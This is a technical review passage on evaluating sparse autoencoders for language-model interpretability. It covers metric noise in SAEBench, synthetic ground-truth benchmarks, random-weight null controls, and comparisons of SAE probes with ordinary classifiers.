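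Chanin used the same four SAEs to measure how well each metric separates designs that differ a lot. He divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter between neighbouring checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for one-latent k-sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was only 1.0 for RAVEL's cause score and 0.7 for its isolation score, so using either score from one checkpoint to pick the better SAE is roughly as reliable as guessing.

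### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most design work compares SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin built a second set from four versions of one Matryoshka recipe, which differed only in how many nested groups (one to four) each training step used. Training each version three times from different random starts produced 12 SAEs.

Training the same SAE more than once matters because the result can change a great deal. Chanin cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30% of their features. This can happen even when the reconstruction score is good. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes training runs with limited compute where reconstruction seemed to have converged, but decoder directions from different seeds were barely more similar than random ones.

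For each metric, Chanin split the variation in scores into three parts: differences between the four versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and changes between checkpoints of the same run. The useful part is

share due to version = V_version / (V_version + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

where each V is a variance. In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials.

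Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20, counting each number of latents as a separate score. Four were basic statistics: reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL score. For one-latent k-sparse probing, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. If someone trained each version once and picked the one that scored best on that test, the result would depend mostly on the seeds.

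Even seven may be generous, because the simulation treated all 108 scores per metric as independent, although checkpoints from one run share a seed. This matters most for the RAVEL score, where the seed explains about as much variation as the version (26% against 25%). Rankings from different seeds barely agree on that score, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They agree more on the two sae-probes scores, where the correlation is 0.67.

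Metrics that give repeatable results can still disagree about which SAE is better. On all three seeds, the version with one nested group did better on reconstruction error, while the version with two groups did better on five-latent sae-probes. The rank correlation between pairs of metrics averaged 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the similar ones.

Two measures of autoencoder quality can move in opposite directions. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active when the text was paraphrased fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

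### Why the larger probing test does best

On both sets of SAEs, sae-probes separated designs better than any other metric except the basic statistics. It measures the same kind of thing as ordinary k-sparse probing, but it uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of each classifier's regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) by cross-validation, which tests several strengths on held-out parts of the training data.

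More datasets reduce noise because their errors partly cancel. If errors are independent, averaging over m datasets divides the noise by √m, so going from five to 113 should reduce it by a factor of about 4.8. The standard deviation for one latent falls from 0.009 to 0.001 on the 65,000-latent SAE, and from 0.004 to 0.001 on a 16,000-latent one. The rounding in these figures is too coarse to show whether the number of datasets explains the whole improvement. Tuned regularisation probably helps too, since a badly fitted classifier adds error unrelated to the SAE.

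The improvement has limits, because with 16 latents instead of one or five, a different Matryoshka version scored best on sae-probes for each of the three seeds.

### Building data with known features

A repeatable metric can still be repeatably wrong. To test for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replace the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. For each artificial activation, the program follows four steps:

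1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds make the commonest feature fire 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%.
2. Switch off any feature whose parent is off, and keep at most one child of each parent. About two-thirds of the features belong to such family trees, much as "French legal text" would sit under "French".
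3. Give each remaining feature a random strength, scaled by the strength of its parent.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add them all up, plus a fixed offset.

About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true directions, paired one to one to maximize their total similarity. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest true feature, penalizing both misses and false alarms.

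The results are much less noisy than on a language model. For most SAEs, the spread across the five seeds per setting was too small to see on the charts. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, as on SAEBench. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close together behind it.

The worst mismatch between reconstruction and quality came from Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed even better but matched the true features even less well. The better reconstruction came from exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, nobody could have distinguished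 this from real progress.

SynthSAEBench assumes that features are linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features there should be or how correlated they should be, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" in real networks that the benchmark leaves out.

### Which scores follow the known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of k-sparse probing, TPP and SCR. In a probing task, the probe might have to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. This test cannot cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language.

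The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and MCC. The tasks involve the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumes the SAEs mostly learn.

| Synthetic test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature (1, 4, 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of features (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
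| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing results agree fairly well with the ground truth, but they barely distinguish between SAEs once scores approach the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with ten latents did not correlate with MCC and had a strong negative correlation with F1 (−0.69). It correlated better with MCC on tasks about rare features, which the SAEs were not expected to learn, than on tasks about common ones.

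SCR with ten latents ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, though the metric otherwise seems fairly reliable. Chanin built the perfect SAE by hand, with the true directions as its decoder and the true activations as its latents. The likely reason for its low rank is that a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in one or two latents. Zeroing ten then also removes eight or nine that represent other concepts, and zeroing 500 does far more damage. A worse SAE, with the concept spread over many latents, may lose less. If so, the fall in SCR during training on Gemma is probably a fault of the metric, at least when it zeroes many latents.

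On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation between ten-latent SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. The results from the perfect SAE and the main set of 35 are stronger evidence against SCR. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

### Damaged SAEs

That recommendation has a drawback, which Chanin shows by deliberately damaging a real Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version keeps the encoder but has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent fires on the right text but writes the wrong direction back into the model. The other has random weights and a threshold that gives the same L0 as the original. These runs used fewer datasets than usual, so their scores can be compared only with each other.

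| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't affect the two probing tests or automated interpretability, because all three use only the encoder. Editing a model with an SAE requires the decoder, but sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, doesn't test it. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only audited test that does, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL includes data only for Gemma-2-2B.

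The last column shows how high a score can be without any learning. Random weights reach about 0.74 on both probing tests, so a score of 0.75 may reflect almost no learning, even though it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. For automated interpretability, 0.694 is about what a judge would get by never predicting that a latent fires.

### Two synthetic rankings that disagree

Knowing the true features does not guarantee agreement about which SAE is best. In the long-tailed setting of the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, some features were active on 6% of samples and others on fewer than one in 100,000. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered under 10%, although all four reconstructed the data equally well. The SAEs found almost only the most common features.

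Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simpler version in which every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three still explained around 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. This is strong evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without recovering the directions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that TopK is the best design, and Korznikov and colleagues themselves call TopK's lead an artifact of the simplified setup. The experiment assumes that features switch on independently, which real features do not. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, so the failures should carry over to realistic data. But their data is harsher than a real model in another respect, since it packs 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso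 give an approximation in which the typical overlap between a direction and its nearest neighbour grows with √(ln N / D) for N features in D dimensions. By this approximation, the overlap is about two and a half times as large as in SynthSAEBench.

They then trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first again and Matryoshka last, with average similarities to the true features of 0.64 and 0.31 at 20 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, had ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the same data.

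The two groups trained their SAEs and measured recovery differently, and either difference could have reversed the order. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka an extra training term to revive dead latents. Korznikov and colleagues also let several true features share the same closest latent, which MCC does not allow. So even when the true features are known, a ranking of SAE designs partly reflects how they were trained.

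### What a perfect ranking would leave open

Even if these problems were fixed and a new metric always ranked SAEs correctly, it might not show whether to use an SAE at all. If every SAE in Chanin's audit had scored 0.1 lower on some metric, the spread between runs, the slopes during training, the shares of variance and the rank correlations would be the same. These tests can show that a metric ranks SAEs consistently and, on synthetic data, correctly, but they can't show whether SAEs as a group do better or worse than another method.

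SynthSAEBench's ranking of SAEs is stable, but even a precise comparison of Matryoshka with BatchTopK SAEs would not show the gap between SAEs and supervised probes. The best Matryoshka SAE has an F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a logistic-regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974.

The probes had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, while a latent had no labels and counted as firing whenever its value was above zero. The gap is therefore not a fair measure of how much the SAEs had learned, and some of it may come from the threshold alone. But someone who has labels can also tune thresholds for the latents, so a fair comparison for that person would give both methods the same labels.

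Comparing an SAE with another method may require less precision than ranking SAEs. On SAEBench's probing tasks, the Gemma Scope SAE's best latent scores 19 points below the dense linear probe, a gap more than five times the 3.5 points needed to separate two SAEs. A metric too noisy to rank similar SAEs can therefore still show that the probe is the better classifier.

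## Controls with random parts

The SAE with random weights in Chanin's tests was a null control. People often argue that an SAE scores well on a test and has therefore learned the model's features. The argument assumes that an SAE without learned features would score badly, and null controls test that assumption. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(a score this high | features learned) / P(a score this high | features not learned)

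If the control scores as well as the SAE, the ratio of their scores is close to 1, and the SAE's score provides hardly any evidence that the SAE has learned the features.

A perfect null control for an SAE would have no learned features. Most SAE controls are only partly random, so they retain some learning, and the conclusions they support depend on how much remains.

### Three SAEs with frozen parts

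Korznikov and colleagues built three controls by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder learns as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent's activation depends on a fixed random projection of the activation vector. The decoder learns what to write when the latent fires.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns as usual and each decoder direction may turn a little. Its cosine similarity with its starting direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) has to stay at 0.8 or higher.

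They trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU versions of each control, along with ordinary SAEs, on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents. The detailed comparisons use an L0 of 160 and three random seeds.

They also tried drawing the random directions both uniformly and with the covariance of real activations, which favours directions along which activations vary a lot. The main results use whichever version worked better for each control, which was covariance for the frozen decoder and uniform for the other two. The frozen decoder's "random" directions therefore already contain some information about the model.

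The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
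| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE. A judge then used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent, as half of them did. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test, whereas a judge that picks nothing would score about 0.71 on SAEBench's version, so a high score means more here. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents above 0.7. Some of the controls' best latents still responded to abstract themes, such as deadlines and future events.

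### Do the controls match trained SAEs?

Summarising these results, Korznikov and colleagues say their controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In a summary on Hugging Face, they go further and call SAEs "barely better than random baselines".

These figures come from different controls. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing and 0.659 on probing. No control in the table comes close to the trained SAE on both tests, and all three are clearly worse at reconstruction. Picking the best control separately for each metric also favours the controls, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

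The autoencoder with a frozen decoder probably does well on probing because probing uses only the encoder, as Chanin's experiment with shuffled decoders showed. Its encoder learned from 500 million tokens, although the decoder's directions were random. Editing uses the decoder, and on that task this autoencoder scores barely above the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get.

For probing, the frozen encoder is the better null control. It scores 0.083 below the trained SAE when the probe uses one latent and 0.118 below when it uses five. With five latents, Chanin's SAE with random weights scored 0.114 below its trained counterpart, so two separate experiments give similar estimates of how much a learned encoder adds.

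The frozen encoder also helps test Korznikov and colleagues' claim that very wide SAEs score well on probing partly through chance matches. This effect is real, since random projections score well above 0.5. But although there are 73,728 random projections, 32 times the 2,304 raw channels at the same layer, the best projection does no better than the best channel, for which Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65.

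Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measured how much a score can rise by luck when the best of many candidates is chosen afterwards. For each of 175 concepts, they searched Gemma 3-4B for the channel whose sign best separated 50 words for the concept from the rest of the vocabulary. The best channel scored 0.877 on average, while a channel chosen in advance would score about 0.5 by chance. When they repeated the search with random sets of 50 tokens, 95% of the searches found nothing better than 0.631. Selection alone can therefore raise a score by more than 0.1, but it does not account for the scores of real concepts.

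### What the significance tests show

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the controls. They made 30 comparisons per metric, covering five versions of the controls, two SAE designs and three layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. One of the 21 probing results was easy to achieve because the control had failed to train. That control explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing.

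The remaining comparisons do not show that the scores match, because three seeds are enough to detect only fairly large differences. For example, the difference between 0.721 and 0.692 is not significant, but given the standard deviations in the table, it would have had to be about 0.04 to be significant. The frozen decoder scores 0.052 lower on five-latent probing, which would be significant by the same test, but that difference was not tested.

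Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, which one-latent tests would miss. They answer that the best control stays within 3 to 8% of the trained SAE even with five latents. But in five of their six combinations of design and layer, the trained SAE's lead over the best control is larger with five latents than with one, which gives the objection some support.

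The editing comparisons are even harder to interpret. At layer 19 of Gemma, and on Llama, the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. A control that scores 0.49 is close to them only because neither can edit the model much. The trained SAEs edit well only at layer 12 of Gemma, where every control except the soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse. The claim that a random control can match a trained SAE at editing therefore depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder is.

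### The geometry of the soft-frozen decoder

Write u for a latent's random starting direction and v for any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. A decoder direction w whose cosine with u is 0.8 has the form

w = 0.8u + 0.6v

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The constraint fixes the first part, but training can choose v freely among all the directions perpendicular to u. Suppose that the model represents "is written in French" along a direction f. In 2,304 dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so training can set v very close to f. The latent's decoder direction then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the French feature.

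This is far more than chance would give. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with f.

Korznikov and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a probability argument. They consider the set of all directions within a cosine of 0.8 of at least one starting direction, which are the only directions the decoder can take. With n = 2,304 dimensions, m = 73,728 latents and a threshold of τ = 0.8, the probability that a given feature lies in this set is at most

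m × exp(−nτ²/2) = 73,728 × exp(−737) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

They infer that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with features more closely than its random starting directions did by chance, and that it must succeed by combining these nearly fixed directions.

The bound correctly shows that no latent can point exactly at the French feature, but it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6, which a latent can reach for practically every feature. Trained SAEs are not exactly aligned either. On Chanin's synthetic data, their average cosine with the matched true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

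Nobody has checked whether training uses this freedom to point at features, but Korznikov and colleagues' results with stricter thresholds suggest that the freedom matters. The table shows those results alongside results for the fully trained SAE and for a frozen decoder whose directions were drawn in the same uniform way. The second column gives the largest possible size of the learned part, √(1 − τ²).

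| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the three middle rows and stress that probing and editing scores hardly change. In the last row, letting each decoder direction turn by up to about 18 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.95) raises the RAVEL editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, three-quarters of the way to the fully trained SAE's score. A small amount of learning in the decoder seems to be enough for editing, but random directions alone are not. Probing scores don't show this pattern, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

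The 0.8 threshold comes from the training of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, most of its decoder directions had hardly moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines between its decoder directions and their starting directions clustered near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training, meaning that an SAE gets most of its reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions.

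Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar when they scored SAEs during training. Many SAEBench metrics had reached most of their final value after 50 million of 500 million tokens, which is also 10%. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can therefore move about as far as those of an ordinary SAE early in training. RAVEL cannot distinguish the soft-frozen SAE from a finished one. This is a flaw in the benchmark, but it is a weaker result than a match between a trained SAE and a random one.

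### SAEs trained on random models

The other common null control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. If an SAE scores well on an untrained transformer, that score cannot depend on features that a transformer learns in training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of random Pythia model. The first was Pythia before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix, but only one of the two also had random embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. In a harsher control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that repeats of the same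 token had different vectors.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents. A judge then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the latent had fired on the marked tokens. On the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the harsher control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. This is consistent with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

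The latents themselves explain much of this result. In the random models, many responded to a single word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". Such a latent is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. One latent in the trained model instead responded to several words in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation equally among eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low. Some latents in the trained model had high entropy and were still easy to describe, whereas in the random models latents that responded to many tokens tended to score badly. So the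 trained and random models did differ, but the average interpretability score hid the difference.

A random network can contain interpretable structure because text already has it. Any one word is rare, so a list of which words are present is sparse. Suppose the model's input is x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are directions for words. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse z and new directions that an SAE can still find. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers with ReLUs can make data look sparser than it was, but they leave open which effect matters more.

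The SAE's result on the random model is therefore correct, since the word directions it finds are really there. But it would be a mistake to treat a high interpretability score as evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs extract nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs did considerably better on trained models. They suggest that rare events in text tend to be meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

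### SAEBench's test on Pythia-1B

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of control on more of their metrics. They used 100 million tokens to train TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the trained model and the other on the model before training.

The trained model's SAEs scored clearly higher than the random model's on k-sparse probing and SCR. On probing, the random model's SAEs did no better than raw residual-stream channels. On interpretability, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random model's, and both sets scored far higher than raw channels. The judge in this test had to recognise whole passages instead of marked tokens, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of Heap and colleagues. Both experiments suggest that interpretability scores depend only weakly on whether the model has learned anything.

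SAEs on the random model scored better on TPP than SAEs on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding that TPP is a bad metric. They designed it to compare SAEs on the same model, and it measures changes in the accuracy of probes trained on that model. Probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. On the sparse-probing tasks, a probe on the whole activation is 84% accurate for the random model and 94% accurate for the trained model.

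The warning is fair, but the lower starting accuracy does not obviously explain the result. A probe that starts at 84% has less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 94%, which on its own should lower the random model's TPP. However, weak probes may be easier to disrupt because more texts lie close to their decision boundary. Or the random model's evidence for each profession may be concentrated in a few single-word latents, so that zeroing the latent for "dental" harms only the dentist probe. In that case the latents would be well separated, as TPP indicates, even though they only detect words. The result adds little to the case against TPP, and Chanin's synthetic data is much better evidence.

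A model with random weights cannot serve as a control for some SAEBench metrics. The unlearning metric needs a model that can answer questions about biology, and the absorption metric needs one that represents spelling. Loss recovered is also uninformative, because a random model predicts text so badly that a faithful reconstruction cannot improve its predictions.

### Passing and failing a null control

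An SAE passes a null control if it clearly outscores the random version. Passing shows that training the part that the control randomises improved the score, but the improvement need not come from recovering the model's features. For example, trained SAEs beat the frozen controls on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, yet in the synthetic experiments SAEs could explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the true directions.

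If the SAE fails to beat the control, the score cannot support the claim that it learned features in the part that was random in the control. This failure has at least three possible causes. The SAE may have learned nothing useful, the metric may be too easy or too noisy to show what it learned, or the control may still contain enough learning to score well. The last cause probably explains the soft-frozen decoder's editing score. In their discussion, Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In their abstract for the ICML conference, they conclude that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. Their evidence supports this conclusion much better than the claim that SAEs barely beat random baselines.

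A control may also score well because a large random dictionary is useful. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when decoder directions stay nearly random, the encoder mainly learns to pick good combinations of them, though they don't claim to have confirmed this. The frozen decoder, which had 73,728 directions, explained 57% of the variance, and its best latent classified texts better than the best raw channel.

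Learning the encoder seems to matter for how well a unit's name predicts its activations. In an analysis of clinical-trial predictions, *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares an SAE with an untrained dictionary of random projections. A language model given only the units' names predicted the activations of the random units less accurately. However, Nalagatla and colleagues detect concepts without a trained dictionary, using the signs of a trained model's raw channels. In running text, their detectors ranked a token that belonged to the concept above one that did not 82 to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

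## Contests with ordinary classifiers

Null controls all contain an SAE, so they can't show whether to use one at all. That requires testing SAEs against the classifiers people would otherwise use. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

### The tasks and the contestants

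Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because people already use it for practical purposes and because SAEs seemed to have a fair chance of doing well at it. If each latent represents one concept, a classifier limited to a few latents has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. That should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a larger version of the model in SAEBench, with SAEs from Gemma Scope.

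Every classifier in the main contest sees only the activation of a text's last token, whereas SAEBench's own k-sparse probing averages over the whole text. The SAE probes are k-sparse probes with k = 16 and k = 128, on SAEs of three widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents, which makes six per dataset. Five baselines work from the raw activation instead:

- logistic regression, which is the dense linear probe
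- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by looking at the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

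Kantamneni and colleagues ran everything at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept that occupies one latent at another layer might be spread over many at layer 20, which would hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one. However, they chose k and L0 partly by looking at test scores, which gives the SAE probes a slight advantage.

### The quiver of arrows

Counting how often the best SAE probe beats the best baseline on test data would overstate what SAEs offer, because a user has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagine a practitioner with a quiver of methods and ask what happens when SAE probes join it:

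1. Train the five baselines and tune their settings.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data, meaning labelled examples held back from training, and record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the quiver and pick again, still by validation AUC. Record the test AUC of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If P is the set of baselines and P′ is the same set plus the SAE probes, then

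gain = AUC_test(choice from P′) − AUC_test(choice from P)

This is a form of marginal gain in which the practitioner picks only one method at a time. It does not cover a single classifier that takes both latents and raw activations.

The gain can be negative. In a hypothetical example, logistic regression detects French with an AUC of 0.96 on validation data and an SAE probe gets 0.97, so the practitioner switches to the SAE probe. If the test AUCs are 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.93 for the SAE probe, the gain is −0.02. Whenever the practitioner keeps a baseline, the gain is zero.

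In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average gain across all 113 was slightly below zero. The other 99 datasets added no gain or loss, so the SAE probes on those 14 must have done a little worse, on average, than the baselines they replaced.

Six extra candidates mean six more chances of a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this may handicap the SAEs, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, without the quiver, the SAEs still lost. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did clearly better.

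### Scarce, lopsided, mislabelled and unfamiliar data

SAE probes predictably do worse than dense probes when labels are plentiful, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activation. Tests where a dense probe should struggle are more interesting.

| Condition | What varied | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Quiver |
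| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for eight datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The quiver doesn't work for the last two conditions because it relies on validation data that resemble the test data. With label noise, the validation labels are wrong too.

SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. The procedure picked them for up to 40 datasets in some settings, but this count means little when data are scarce, because many methods then get a perfect validation score and the procedure broke ties in favor of the SAE.

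Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in a blog post originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* On a smaller collection of datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time when the amount of training data varied, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. They won on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of labels were flipped, and on more than 60% when there was more noise. The post now opens with a note that the results have become substantially more negative.

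*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains what went wrong with the noisy datasets. Some SAE probes had higher test scores, but validation AUC did not reliably show when the SAE probe would be better. A method that wins on 40% of datasets doesn't help a user who can't identify which 40%. Win rates also ignore the size of wins and losses. In the scarce-data tests, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses with the fewest examples.

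Distribution shift produced the clearest failures. In one of the eight altered datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains "living room", and the test texts are translated into French. A latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC above 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and did not fire on the French.

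The researchers also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in performance on shifted data. They used OpenAI's o1 to rank the top eight latents for each of three tasks by relevance, based on the latents' descriptions, and then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. So the drop came mostly from the relevant latents, which were narrower than their descriptions.

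### How a weak baseline makes a winner

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Kantamneni and colleagues could not get the dataset, so they looked for other possible explanations for the difference.

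One candidate was pooling, the way a classifier combines information from all the tokens in a text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had taken each latent's highest value in the text. This suits latents well, because if a latent for pathogens fires on one word in the middle of a long prompt, the maximum preserves that. They had pooled the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each raw channel. This was unfair to the baseline, because a single channel usually has no meaning of its own, and the maxima of different channels come from different tokens, so together they form a vector that the model never computed.

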